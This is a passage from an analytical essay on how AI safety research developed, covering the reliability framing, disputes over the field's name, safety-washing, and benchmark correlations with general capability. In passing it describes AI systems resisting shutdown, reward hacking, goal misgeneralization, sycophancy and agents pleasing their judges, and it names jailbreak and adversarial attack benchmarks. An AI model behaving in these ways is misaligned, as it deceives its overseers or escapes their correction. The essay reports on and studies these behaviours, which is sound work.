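Misaligned goals stayed on all the broad agendas, and institutions discuss them more openly now than they did in 2018. The two rows that omit them are programmes whose funders set out to pay for reliability. It is much harder to say whether work on goals receives a larger share of the money than in 2015, because nobody seems to have counted later grants by subject across funders, and the laboratories don't publish what they spend on each subject.

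The dates also suggest that the causes differed. Critch and Krueger in 2020 and Hendrycks and Mazeika in June 2022 discussed existential risk openly before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so alarm at its successors can't explain their papers. The reliability framing did help Hendrycks, who used hazard analysis to make an argument about extinction to engineers. But he was already concerned, so his case shows that the framing helped him present the idea to an audience and doesn't show how many of them accepted it.

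The behaviour of newer models explains governments' and laboratories' concern about misaligned goals better than the reliability framing does. The NSF had heard that framing since the 2015 open letter, and the result was more research on reliability. Officials took up loss of control after 2022, when capable systems were in public use, and laboratories' statements on misalignment increasingly concern behaviour that their own testers have seen. The framing may still have made it easier for officials to take up a strange new problem by letting them treat it as a malfunction, a category they already knew.

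## Whether the line between near-term and long-term concerns was blurred

Calling loss of control a malfunction groups it with chatbots that invent facts. Some people welcome this because it connects present dangers with future ones, while others fear that it makes the worse danger easier to overlook. They are partly arguing about two different questions, whether the boundary between near-term and long-term concerns became less clear after 2015 and whether that did any harm. Near-term concerns are about harms from present systems, such as biased software or self-driving car crashes, while long-term concerns are about much more capable systems and extend to human extinction.

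### Time and type of failure

The boundary between present and future is not the boundary between reliability and misaligned goals. Both kinds of failure can occur in present systems and in future ones:

| | Reliability | Misaligned goals |
|---|---|---|
| Present systems | A speech recogniser fails on unfamiliar accents | A game-playing program exploits a glitch to run up its score |
| Much more capable systems | A system that runs a power grid misjudges a situation it has never met | A machine resists shutdown so that it can keep making paperclips |

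Public debate in 2016 mostly ignored this second distinction. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Baum (2016) described one group of experts who wanted action now against superintelligent machines and another who dismissed the fear as speculative. He quoted Kate Crawford of Microsoft, who had called superintelligence at worst "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today".

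*Concrete Problems* deliberately blurred the line between near-term and long-term concerns. Amodei and colleagues chose problems that were "ready for experimentation today" but that they expected to matter for later systems too. The paper still kept reliability distinct from goals by sorting its problems according to whether the objective or the learning process was at fault.

MIRI, the organisation most closely associated with the older worry about misaligned goals, also connected present problems with future ones by treating a reliability problem as part of that worry. In 2016 *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, set out eight research topics for systems far more advanced than those of the day. The first was how a system can notice that its training data leave the right answer open. The paper illustrated this with an old parable about an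 army program trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the Soviet tanks in its training photographs stood in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud, so the program learned to measure brightness. Taylor and colleagues wanted a program that would notice which photographs were missing and ask about them. They wrote that *Concrete Problems* discussed a very similar problem under distributional change, and that "the underlying technical challenge is the same".

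Journalists kept near-term and long-term concerns separate. In the podcast that Conn introduced, Amodei told Baum that most stories about the paper had headlines like "Google Gets Practical About AI Concerns". He was pleased that they had avoided alarm about killer robots. A newspaper reader would have learned that serious engineers were working on practical problems, but probably not that one of those engineers saw the same problems in Bostrom's scenarios.

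Experts focused on near-term AI and those focused on long-term AI also remained divided. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, still sorted them into "presentist" and "futurist" factions. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, a later paper on research priorities, argued that writers used the distinction ambiguously and inconsistently, and warned against giving it too much prominence. The line had therefore blurred more between technical problems than between research communities. Much of the remaining divide was between people worried about superintelligence and people who studied bias and privacy, to whom the reliability framing had offered little.

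### The case for joining the concerns

Baum's argument in 2016 has three premises. Some steps that people can take now would reduce both near-term and long-term dangers. Taking those steps doesn't require anyone to decide which dangers are worse. And the steps are useful enough to be worth taking. He concluded that the two camps could cooperate without settling their dispute, and he proposed three steps:

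- Researchers should come to value AI for its benefit to society more than as technology for its own sake. Baum thought that both camps would struggle until they did.
- They should do more technical work on safety. A drone that hunts terrorists should not kill civilians, and a superintelligence that trades shares should not physically attack people. Baum called both of these negative side effects, the first problem in *Concrete Problems*.
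- Governments should write policy for AI. Baum thought they had little capacity to do so, because computer scientists had few links with government, much of the technology industry distrusted regulation, and private salaries kept experts out of public service.

Better norms and more capable regulators could help with almost any danger from AI. Only the technical step depends on present methods working for future systems, and Baum's two examples make that look easier than it is. The drone's designers know about the civilians and can include them in its objective, but the share-trading machine's designers might never have thought of an attack, and the machine might resist their attempts to correct it.

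Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, gave each camp a different reason to pay attention to the other. People worried about the long term should care about present issues because today's research directions, policies and collaborations could significantly affect what happens later. People worried about the present could use the long-term camp's forecasts and contingency plans. Neither reason requires a technique to carry over from one kind of system to another. A regulator that learned to inspect medical software might later inspect a much more capable system with entirely new methods, and its early experience would still help. Their case is therefore stronger than Baum's technical step, but it gives less support to reliability research in particular.

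Joining the concerns could still be a mistake if they compete for money, people or attention. An essay published by the Future of Life Institute (2018) found little competition for funding or talent, because people choose subjects according to what they already care about. Those who care most about social justice are more likely to study biased algorithms, while those most concerned with the distant future are more likely to study superintelligence. The essay did find competition for media attention, but suggested that giving essentially all the airtime to current concerns could in theory resolve it.

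Both parts of this answer weaken the bridge claim. If researchers keep working on what they already care about, reliability work won't draw them away from the problem of misaligned goals, but it won't lead others to it either. A public that hears only about current concerns can't learn about long-term ones, which is close to what the dilution claim predicts. The essay's better argument is that interpretability and adversarial examples are relevant to both present and future systems, so some of the work serves both camps regardless of what the researchers care about.

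*Bridging the gap*, a paper on AI policy, proposes a way for people with near-term and long-term concerns to cooperate without blurring the line between them. It borrows the legal idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same measure for different reasons. One person could support compulsory testing of AI systems out of concern about biased hiring software and another out of concern about extinction, and both could say so openly. The reliability framing left extinction out of technical papers, although the framing's supporters could have stated both concerns.

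### Whether work on present systems carries over

Baum's technical step and Amodei's hope for his five problems both depend on methods developed on present systems helping with much more capable ones. The methods might not help, either because developers build future systems differently or because systems built the same way become clever enough to defeat them.

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, argued in 2016 that developers might build AI that matches human abilities without any new idea about how intelligence works. He called this "prosaic" AI. He thought it would most likely come from reinforcement learning, and that nobody had a ready method for training such a system to pursue human values. His example was an organisation run by software that learns to maximise profit. It might sell widgets more cheaply than its human competitors, but it might also influence governments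 and extort money. If existing methods were enough to produce this danger, researchers could use them to start working on it.

A participant in an Open Philanthropy workshop on AI safety objected in 2018 that this underestimates how much technology changes. In the 1890s New York had more than 100,000 working horses, and their manure threatened public health. Businesses were set up to sweep crossings, cart manure away and turn dead horses into glue. When cars replaced horses, the manure problem disappeared. Street collisions remained, but airbags and stop lights have nothing in common with measures against runaway horses. Safety researchers could similarly be working on a problem that will disappear, or on a solution that future systems will make useless.

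The same objector listed features of machine learning that might not last. One was training a system before deploying it. Without separate training and deployment stages, distribution shift would be hard even to define. Another was the idea that a system optimises a distinct objective, which much research on reward depends on. A change of methods could therefore make work on reliability, goals, or both obsolete.

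So far Christiano's premise has held up better. Developers still build the leading systems by training neural networks and use reinforcement learning heavily. Reward hacking, which *Concrete Problems* described in 2016, also preceded the attack on Hugging Face ten years later. At least one method carried over. In 2017 Christiano and several colleagues trained simulated robots and game-playing agents by asking people which of two short clips of behaviour they preferred, and OpenAI later used a version of this method to train ChatGPT.

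Taylor and colleagues had set a harder test, under which a solution is unsatisfactory in the long term if it depends on the system not knowing something it could discover, or not thinking of some strategy. Training on human preferences has trouble meeting this test. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini explain that the method is useful because people can judge a good answer more easily than they can write one. They expect direct human supervision to become impractical, and for some tasks impossible, as systems improve. The method works only while the system cannot produce bad answers that its judges mistake for good ones. It kept working when it was extended from video games to ChatGPT, but that does not guarantee it will work for later systems.

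Taylor and colleagues also asked for much more accuracy than reliability engineers usually do. They discussed conformal prediction, a technique that gives a set of possible answers and can guarantee, under certain assumptions, that the set includes the right one about 95% of the time. But they wanted guarantees that after some period a system makes no significant mistakes, because even a small mistake can be catastrophic in a safety-critical system.

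Hardly any method in use today would pass that test, and nobody can fully test a method on systems that don't exist yet. A method that eventually fails might still be worth having if it keeps the systems before that point under control. Taylor and colleagues also called the more practical work in *Concrete Problems* valuable. The record since 2016 suggests that the problems in that paper persisted in more capable systems, while most of the proposed solutions have not yet been shown to work.

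### The quarrel over the label "AI safety"

The bluntest complaints about dilution concern the name of the field. Around the end of 2022, a researcher who shared Yudkowsky's pessimism argued on an online forum that people should drop the label "AI safety" if it led them to mistake a hard problem for a much easier one. The hard problem was to safely build an AI powerful enough to end the period of danger, while the easier one was to "build a safe-but-useless AI that I can argue counts as an 'AGI'" (artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly the full range of human abilities).

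The post criticized the idea that a harmless system would be a success, and the attitude that safety means never taking risks. It did not blame robustness research. Its author followed Yudkowsky in calling an AGI "safe" if using it carries no more than a 50% chance of killing over a billion people. On the scale of "nines" that Hendrycks and Mazeika took from reliability engineering, a 50% chance of success is 0.3 nines. Engineers normally start with a system that mostly works and add nines, but the author thought nearly all the difficulty lay in getting from almost certain disaster to an even chance.

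Some of the replies came closer to blaming reliability. One reader wanted to call the subject "AGI x-safety" because people could confuse "AI safety" with mundane risks such as accidents with robots and self-driving cars. Another agreed that listeners could take "safety" to mean "ok, so let's make the self-driving cars not crash", but defended the word. This reader argued that such listeners are at least already thinking about AI systems that do unintended harm, so one can then present existential risk as an extreme case. The same reader thought "alignment" was a worse term, since OpenAI had used it to describe a model that followed instructions better, which did nothing to reduce existential risk.

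The complaint about "alignment" weakens the case against the reliability framing. "Alignment" is a term for the concern about misaligned goals, and according to this reader it had lost its meaning too. If so, avoiding the language of reliability would not have protected the older concern. Companies and researchers can stretch any term that has become respectable. At about this time Yudkowsky and others began calling their subject "notkilleveryoneism", a deliberately clumsy word that nobody would use for work on making chatbots better behaved. They were objecting to the stretching of the older terms, not to research on robustness.

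In a further reply to the post, a commenter defended reliability directly, citing Hendrycks and describing safety as a continuing process with several layers, including monitoring, robustness and alignment. The post's author wanted to abandon the word "safety" but agreed that all of these layers seemed necessary. The two disagreed about whether the first developers of an AGI should use it for a single decisive act to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one.

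The workshop participant who had written about horses objected to the label for a different reason. He thought researchers could equally well describe much of their safety work as doing machine learning better. Calling it "safety" added nothing at best, in his view, and at worst gave AI safety an undeserved bad reputation. People who feared for humanity and people who wanted better classifiers could therefore both think that robustness researchers should stop calling their work "safety".

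### The complaint from the other side

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) wrote that a narrow focus on existential risk had "perhaps overshadowed" decades of progress in building robust and reliable systems. They feared that researchers with other motives might feel excluded, that the public might think AI safety deals only with extinction, and that people who doubt predictions of existential risk might resist safety measures altogether.

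They supported this with a literature review. In November 2023 they searched two academic databases for work on AI or machine learning that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", then followed up the references of 11 influential papers. They kept 383 of the 2,783 papers they found and sorted them into eight types of risk. The largest type was noise and outliers, meaning errors from mislabelled, unusual or corrupted data. The smallest was "undesirable behavior", which they illustrated with papers on whether agents accept correction and what happens when an agent can rewrite its own code.

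This ranking is odd evidence that anything has overshadowed reliability, since a reliability problem comes first and the type of problem closest to the older worry comes last. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh may be right about public discussion, but they did not measure it. The ranking is not safe evidence for the dilution claim either, because the search term "robust" favours reliability and, as they acknowledge, they left out the online forums and most of the preprints in which much of the work on misaligned goals appears.

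Fearnley and Habli (2025) make the historical claim more carefully in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that the meaning of "safety" in AI has expanded. They borrow the term "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who noticed that ideas about harm tend to expand over time. "Bullying" once meant repeated, deliberate aggression by a stronger child. It now also covers milder acts ("vertical" creep) and different kinds of acts, such as intimidation online or among adults at work ("horizontal" creep). Fearnley and Habli start from safety science, the discipline behind engineering standards for cars and industrial equipment, which usually defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Relative to that definition, they class concern for users' emotional wellbeing as vertical creep, and concern about systemic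 injustice and existential risk as horizontal creep.

On this account, reliability was the original subject and superintelligence was added later. Yet killing everyone is surely harm to human health, and safety engineers already define risk by combining how likely a harm is with how severe it is. Extinction would then be an extremely severe case of a harm they already consider, rather than a new kind of harm. Fearnley and Habli answer that existential risk also covers the loss of human agency and of the ability to create a worthwhile future. Those losses go beyond the engineers' definition, but extinction itself still falls within it.

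They do not say whether the expansion has been good or bad. One benefit they see is that, with more kinds of harm to consider, a developer writing a safety case has to state which ones it covers. Safety cases are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use, and British nuclear engineers began writing them more than 60 years ago. The drawbacks include vagueness and factional disputes. After an international summit on AI safety in 2023, the philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun". He was objecting to the addition of human rights and development goals, not robustness.

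### Too technical for deployed systems

*Concrete Problems* also has critics who think it was still too far removed from real accidents. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) compared three of the original paper's five problems with real failures.

They used two fatal crashes as examples for safe exploration. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, after failing to identify her as a pedestrian because she was crossing outside a crosswalk. In 2016 a Tesla on autopilot hit a truck in Florida because it could not distinguish the truck's white side from the sky. Both look like failures under distribution shift. But American crash investigators also examined why nobody had stepped in. Uber's managers could review how their test drivers behaved but rarely did, and the driver in Tempe had been looking at a phone. The investigators blamed an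 inadequate safety culture. The Tesla driver could have taken over but relied too much on the autopilot.

Their example for scalable oversight was a cancer adviser that IBM built for a Texas hospital, which spent $62 million on it over five years. Privacy law kept the system from using patient records, so it learned from guidelines and journal articles. Regulators then approved a new drug based on results from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised their treatment guidelines, but four cases were too few to change the system's recommendations. The hospital ended the project before any doctor trusted the system with patients.

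For side effects, Raji and Dobbe chose cases in which the company's own objective was the problem. Netflix released customers' viewing records for a competition to improve its recommendations, and customers sued over their privacy. Raji and Dobbe object that Amodei and colleagues judged accidents against the designer's intentions, which may themselves harm other people. Netflix and its customers wanted different things, so there is no single L∗ in this case, and reducing the objective gap for the company could have left its customers worse off.

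Raji and Dobbe chose a handful of cases to fit the problems, so they can't show how often organisations are to blame. The technical problems also still matter, since a car that recognises pedestrians depends less on an attentive driver. But their findings do show that researchers on both sides of the argument about dilution, whether they worry about distribution shift or superintelligence, tend to look for the fault inside the machine.

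Specialists in system safety, who study accidents as products of whole organisations, have since extended this criticism. A group at Delft University of Technology responded to the International AI Safety Report with a paper called *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025). *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws lessons from past disasters, argues that specific technical solutions cannot make AI safe on their own. Its recommendations include senior staff responsible for safety, rewards for habitual critics, and honest reviews after near misses. These measures would be equally useful against misaligned goals and faulty classifiers.

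### Which meaning came first

Each of these complaints assumes an original meaning of "AI safety" and treats later additions as a distortion:

| Meaning taken as the original | What then looks like the addition |
|---|---|
| Safety engineering: preventing injury and damage | Existential risk, injustice, emotional harm |
| The older worry: preventing catastrophe from misaligned goals | Robustness of ordinary classifiers, car crashes, bias |
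| *Concrete Problems*: preventing accidents in machine learning systems | Deliberate misuse, harm that companies knowingly accept |
| All prevention of harm from AI | Nothing |

Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the last of these. They say the catastrophic meaning is as old as the phrase "AI safety". Fearnley and Habli describe a different order of events, but both accounts can be right, because the first is about the phrase and the second is about the discipline of safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's evidence is thin, however, since they quote a statement by MIRI without giving its date.

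They don't think age should decide the matter anyway. They ask which definition best explains why researchers in the field belong together, and which would do most to reduce harm. Defining AI safety as a branch of engineering would exclude theoretical arguments such as the orthogonality thesis, and most proposals for regulation. Defining it by catastrophe would push aside work on bias and privacy. They prefer the broad definition partly because a field's boundaries influence which projects get priority and which experts governments listen to.

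People who accept the same broad definition can still divide a budget differently. One can believe that misaligned goals threaten billions of lives and deserve most of the money, while another spends everything on robustness.

The definition of safety research also affects how some of the evidence looks. Suppose 100 papers a year deal with misaligned goals and 900 with robustness, and at first only the 100 count as safety research. If the 900 are later counted too, the share of safety research that deals with goals falls from 100% to 10%, although nobody has changed subject. Part of any apparent dilution may be this kind of relabelling. To support the dilution claim, critics would have to show that the field lost work on misaligned goals, and their complaints about the label contain no examples of that.

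## Whether reliability research made safety-washing easier

Counting more papers as safety research misleads people even when nobody intends it. Critics make the harsher charge of safety-washing against researchers and companies that benefit from calling their work safety research. Reliability work seems an obvious target for this charge, because companies need reliable products anyway and could describe ordinary engineering as a service to humanity.

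### The history of the word

*Safetywashing*, a short 2022 post on LessWrong, proposed the term by analogy with greenwashing, in which a company exaggerates how environmentally friendly it is. Its main example was the oil company Chevron, which owns a two-acre butterfly preserve in California, spends little on it, and has spent many millions advertising it on television. (A footnote acknowledges that the source is a book hostile to Chevron.) According to the post, the same thing could be expected in AI, because people have more reason to exaggerate their contribution to alignment as the field attracts more money. The only AI example was a new company that planned to train a model to use every API, the interfaces through which programs communicate, and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". The post's description of the company was based only on its website, and the argument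 seemed to be that such a system would collect feedback about what people prefer.

That argument is about alignment, not reliability, because learning what people prefer is a proposed remedy for misaligned goals. The post's only example from AI was therefore a doubtful use of alignment language.

A reader of the post *Safetywashing* recalled often hearing the word earlier, in 2018, while working on AI ethics, mostly on Twitter and perhaps Slack. The post's author had searched LessWrong and Google before publishing and found little. If the reader's memory is right, the complaint was common among people who studied present harms well before it became standard among those who feared misaligned goals.

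In January 2023 a post on another forum listed ways a company might safety-wash. It could choose whichever approach to safety suits it, talk about safety when it means that its chatbot is not hateful, or set up a safety team, publicise it and give it little power. A reader objected that anyone can measure a firm's carbon emissions or inspect how a farm treats its animals, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety, so people could use the term "safety-washing" to attack those who favour a different approach. This reader thought the arguments for existential risk were flimsy and saw nothing wrong with calling work on nearer dangers "AI safety".

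The post's author accepted the point about bludgeons but wanted to distinguish between developers' motives. One developer might reduce sexism in a model as practice for controlling more dangerous systems, and another because sexism is bad. A third might find controlling dangerous systems too hard, work on sexism because it is easier, and call the result safety. All three could publish the same paper, though only the third is open to the charge of safety-washing.

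### Deceit and honest mistakes

People can also mislabel their own work in good faith. According to the 2022 post, some hotels ask guests to reuse towels out of real concern, and the signs probably do a little good. One reader of the post described leaving a well-paid job to work on AI policy in the European Parliament, then later deciding that the policy work had mainly looked like a contribution to safety. The reader believed most colleagues in the field were making similar errors.

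A company misleads the public if it advertises a score as a safety achievement when it knows that a larger model would have scored higher anyway. A robustness researcher who overestimates how much the work matters for future systems is making an honest mistake. Public criticism might deter the company, but the researcher needs a better way to measure what the work adds.

### How ordinary progress can pass for robustness

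If robustness improves whenever models improve, a developer can train a larger model, test it in unfamiliar conditions, and truthfully report that it handles them better than last year's model, even if nobody worked on robustness. Developers also have a commercial reason to want this improvement. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI.

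The best evidence that robustness improves in this way comes from image classifiers. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared models' accuracy on data like their training data with their accuracy on data that differed from it. Two of the co-authors, Percy Liang and Ludwig Schmidt, received safety grants for reliability research, as noted above. The study covered more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. For each kind of distribution shift, the researchers plotted one dot per model and fitted a straight line. R² is the share of the variation that the line accounts for, and equals 1 if every dot lies on the line.

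| Familiar data | Changed data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs of common objects | A new set of photographs, collected in much the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet, a larger collection | A new set, collected in much the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Computer-drawn household objects | The same objects with altered light and texture | 39 | 0.975 |
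| Wildlife cameras, models first trained on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

On most of these shifts, a developer who knew a model's ordinary accuracy could predict its accuracy under the changed conditions almost exactly. Longer training, more data of the same kind and different settings changed both accuracies together but hardly ever changed the relationship between them.

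The models still lost accuracy when the data changed. Miller and colleagues got straight lines by stretching both axes with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, which spreads out differences near 0% and 100%. In a simplified mathematical model they proved that, when the data have many dimensions,

Φ⁻¹(accuracy on changed data) ≈ s × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar data)

where s depends on the shift and not on the classifier. They ran a simulation with s = 0.7. At that value, a classifier that gets 90% on familiar data gets 81.5% on changed data, and one that gets 99% gets 94.8%. The loss of accuracy falls from 8.5 points to 4.2. In the notation used earlier, general progress has halved the shift gap, L(q) − L(p), although nobody was trying to reduce it.

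Researchers can remove this effect by measuring a model's "effective robustness", which is how far its accuracy on changed data exceeds what the line predicts. If a model gets 90% on familiar data and 85% on changed data, where the line predicts 81.5%, its effective robustness is 3.5 points. A model that has only moved up the line scores zero, even if it is much more accurate on changed data than its predecessor.

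The pattern has important exceptions. Miller and colleagues also tested models that look for tumours in tissue samples. Among models that were 95% accurate on samples from familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. When they added simple random noise to CIFAR-10 photographs, R² was only 0.44, but it rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same statistical structure as the photographs. Their theory also implies that the line can break down when an adversary who knows the models chooses the change. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can even reverse the relationship, so that classifiers with higher ordinary accuracy do worse on changed data.

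A developer can therefore count on general progress to improve scores under many mild, natural shifts, but not in every hospital or against an attacker. More training of the same kind also would not have fixed the goal misgeneralization in CoinRun.

### Language-model agents

Miller and colleagues mention parallel work that found similar linear trends in language processing, but a system that only classifies text does much less than a current agent. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models as agents on two benchmarks and found that, over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose considerably while reliability improved only a little.

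This appears to contradict the pattern in image classifiers, but the two groups measured different things. Rabanser and colleagues disturbed the agents' work with tool failures, reordered data fields and rephrased instructions, and then calculated

robustness = accuracy under disturbance / normal accuracy

with a maximum of 1. Suppose an agent completes 60% of its tasks normally and 45% when tools fail, and its successor completes 80% and 60%. The raw score under disturbance has risen by 15 points, but the ratio is 0.75 for both. A company could publish the first figure as progress on robustness and a critic could publish the second as evidence of none, and both would be reporting the same test correctly.

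One part of the overall reliability score does reward general ability. It is 1 minus the Brier score, which is the squared difference between an agent's stated confidence and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), averaged over tasks. An agent that succeeds half the time and always states 50% confidence scores 0.75, while one that succeeds 95% of the time and always states 95% scores 0.95, even though each agent's confidence matches its success rate. This measure makes up a third of the overall score, so rising accuracy should have raised the total. The total barely moved, which makes the finding of slow progress more convincing.

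Rabanser and colleagues also use "safety" narrowly, to mean how severe an agent's failures are and how often it breaks its constraints, and they state that they do not evaluate value alignment. They leave safety out of the overall average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would still score well. Reliability researchers can evidently describe their work without claiming to have solved alignment.

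### Testing safety benchmarks against general ability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, a paper with the same title as the forum post, asked which safety benchmarks mostly measure general ability. The idea came from Hendrycks. They worked in three steps:

1. They ran 26 chat models on twelve tests of general ability, including school mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning, and rescaled each test to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
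2. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of the twelve tests on which the models differed most. A model's value on this combination is its capabilities score. The combination accounted for 70.8% of the variation, and scores ran from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen model to 4.85 for the largest Mixtral.
3. They ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two orders agreed. This figure, a Spearman correlation, is 100% if the orders are identical, about 0% if they are unrelated, and negative if more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

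The paper classed any correlation below 40% as low. For comparison, it cited the 81.5% correlation between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance tests. The paper's tests of general ability correlated with one another at 67.5% on average.

| Subject | Benchmark or measure | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | ImageNet-A, natural photographs that fool classifiers | 97.9% |
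| Reliability | Calibration by Brier score | 95.5% |
| Reliability | ANLI, language questions chosen to fool older models | 81.5% |
| Reliability | AdvGLUE, language tasks with typos and paraphrases | 65.5% |
| Reliability | AdvGLUE++, with stronger attacks | 45.8% |
| Reliability | Calibration by root-mean-square error | 20.1% |
| Reliability | GCG, computed suffixes that get past a model's refusals | −28.4% |
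| Reliability | Jailbreak prompts written by people | −31.4% |
| Reliability | PGD, computed changes to images | −41.8% |
| Reliability | TAP, jailbreak prompts written by another model | −42.8% |
| Goals | QuALITY, questions on long texts | 88.8% |
| Goals | ETHICS, everyday moral judgements | 82.2% |
| Goals | MT-Bench, graded conversations | 78.7% |
| Goals | GPQA, graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
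| Goals | Chatbot Arena, votes by the public | 62.1% |
| Goals | MACHIAVELLI, conduct in text adventures | −49.9% |
| Goals | Resistance to sycophancy | −66.8% |

Ren and colleagues compared scores on the two image benchmarks with ordinary ImageNet accuracy, and they compared calibration with accuracy on the same questions. They scored every benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model.

The results for robustness depend on the attack. ImageNet-A, the closest benchmark on the list to natural distribution shift, is almost interchangeable with ordinary accuracy, as Miller and colleagues' work would predict. The typos and paraphrases in AdvGLUE also made little difference to the correlation with general ability, which was already 61.7% on the same tasks without them. Resistance to jailbreaks and computed attacks correlated negatively with general ability. More capable chat models resisted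 jailbreaks somewhat less well, so a developer could not have raised those scores just by training a larger model.

Calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right, depends on the formula. The Brier score, before anyone subtracts it from 1, splits into two parts:

Brier score = (calibration error)² + refinement

The Brier score includes a refinement term that shrinks as a model becomes more accurate, regardless of how well calibrated the model is. The root-mean-square measure leaves this term out. A developer who wanted to present a larger model as better calibrated would choose the Brier score, but so would a researcher who had used it for years to compare methods on a single model, where the refinement term is less of a problem.

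Ren and colleagues also report that early work by Hendrycks and Dietterich on corrupted images used measures that controlled for general ability, but later researchers drifted to measures that did not. In out-of-distribution detection, researchers still commonly compare methods on the same model. The drift is the most direct evidence that reliability research became easier to misuse, although it concerns convenience and gives no sign of deceit. Hendrycks was also criticising his own work, since he had helped create both ImageNet-A and ETHICS.

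### The same weakness in alignment benchmarks

Five of the ten reliability measures in the table and five of the seven measures that concern goals are above the 40% line. Ren and colleagues did not group their results this way, and a different grouping would change the counts, but the reliability benchmarks do not look easier to use for safety-washing than the others.

In Chatbot Arena, members of the public ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. In MT-Bench, a language model grades conversations by standards meant to match people's preferences. People prefer competent answers, so a model can rise in both rankings by getting better at programming. An agent with a wrong goal could rise too, as long as it pleased its judges. Researchers have used GPQA and QuALITY to study scalable oversight, one of the three problems in *Concrete Problems* that concern the objective,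 but a model's score on either test measures only how well it answers difficult questions.

ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise what people consider right. Larger models do better on it, but they were also more inclined to tell users what the users wanted to hear. A high ETHICS score therefore does not prove that a model has good values, because a model can know a rule without being inclined to follow it.

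A company looking for a flattering safety score in 2024 would have found one even if nobody had described AI risk as a reliability problem, and it could have called its more capable model better aligned. This weakens the claim that the reliability framing is to blame for safety-washing, though the framing did give companies several more scores to choose from.

Ren and colleagues go further and call alignment theory a counterproductive guide for machine learning research. Their list of "dubious intuitive arguments" includes the comparison with King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for, and the distinction between goal misgeneralization and ordinary failures to generalize. Their correlations can't settle whether these arguments are sound. MT-Bench has no test like the CoinRun experiment, where moving the coin revealed that an agent had learned the wrong goal. Ren and colleagues also concede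 that if dangerous edge cases persist in more capable models, current alignment benchmarks fail to capture them. That is a reason to build better benchmarks for misaligned goals.

### What a correlation can show

A property can be important and still improve with general ability. A car that recognises more pedestrians kills fewer of them, whether or not its maker improved the recognition on purpose. Ren and colleagues argue that safety researchers should work on problems that larger models won't solve anyway, because extra research is more useful there. That is sensible advice as long as larger models keep improving on the other problems, and do so before those problems cause harm.

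They also point out that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good. A benchmark that assigned scores at random would correlate with nothing. Better scores on one kind of safety can also accompany greater danger overall. A larger model may misread fewer photographs but know much more about making weapons. On tests of knowledge useful for biological, chemical and computer attacks, where a higher score means less dangerous knowledge, the correlations ranged from −81.1% to −87.5%.

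The correlations near the 40% threshold are imprecise because there were so few models. By a standard approximation, a correlation of 40% among 26 independent models is compatible with a true value from about 2% to 68%. These models were not independent, because eight were different sizes of Qwen 1.5. The correlation for MT-Bench is high enough to stay above the threshold despite this uncertainty, but the one for AdvGLUE++ could easily fall on the other side.

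All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and today's leading systems are much more capable. Ren and colleagues suspect that ANLI and ImageNet-A measured something distinct in older models but stopped doing so as models improved. Their other figures may also be different for newer models.

The closest thing to a replication is *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of benchmarks for the safety of agents. Across the original 21 models, general ability had a correlation of −0.45 with the measure of misalignment. The correlation was 0.07 in the 19 models added later and −0.16 in all 40. In one batch of six new models, it was 0.54. Within single companies' model families, some correlations were positive and others negative, and they averaged close to zero. Models from different companies differed in safety even when they had similar scores on knowledge tests.

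These results suggest that some agent-safety scores measure more than general ability, and that a correlation from a few dozen models can largely disappear with more models. They don't show whether the figures for robustness or preference would still hold, because *Safety, or Just Capability?* tested other benchmarks. On a jailbreak test that the audit also examined, 11 of 22 models refused every harmful request, so the test can't show which of those 11 is safest.

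### The dispute over x-risk sheets

Hendrycks and Mazeika anticipated much of this in 2022. They used the term "capabilities externalities" for gains in general ability that are a side effect of pursuing a safety goal, and warned that training on users' preferences about everyday tasks can just make a model more capable. Anomaly detection, for instance, improves as image classifiers become more accurate, but when they plotted the two scores, they found methods that improved detection with little change in accuracy. They therefore asked researchers to measure a method's effect on both safety and general ability, and to show that it improves the balance between them.

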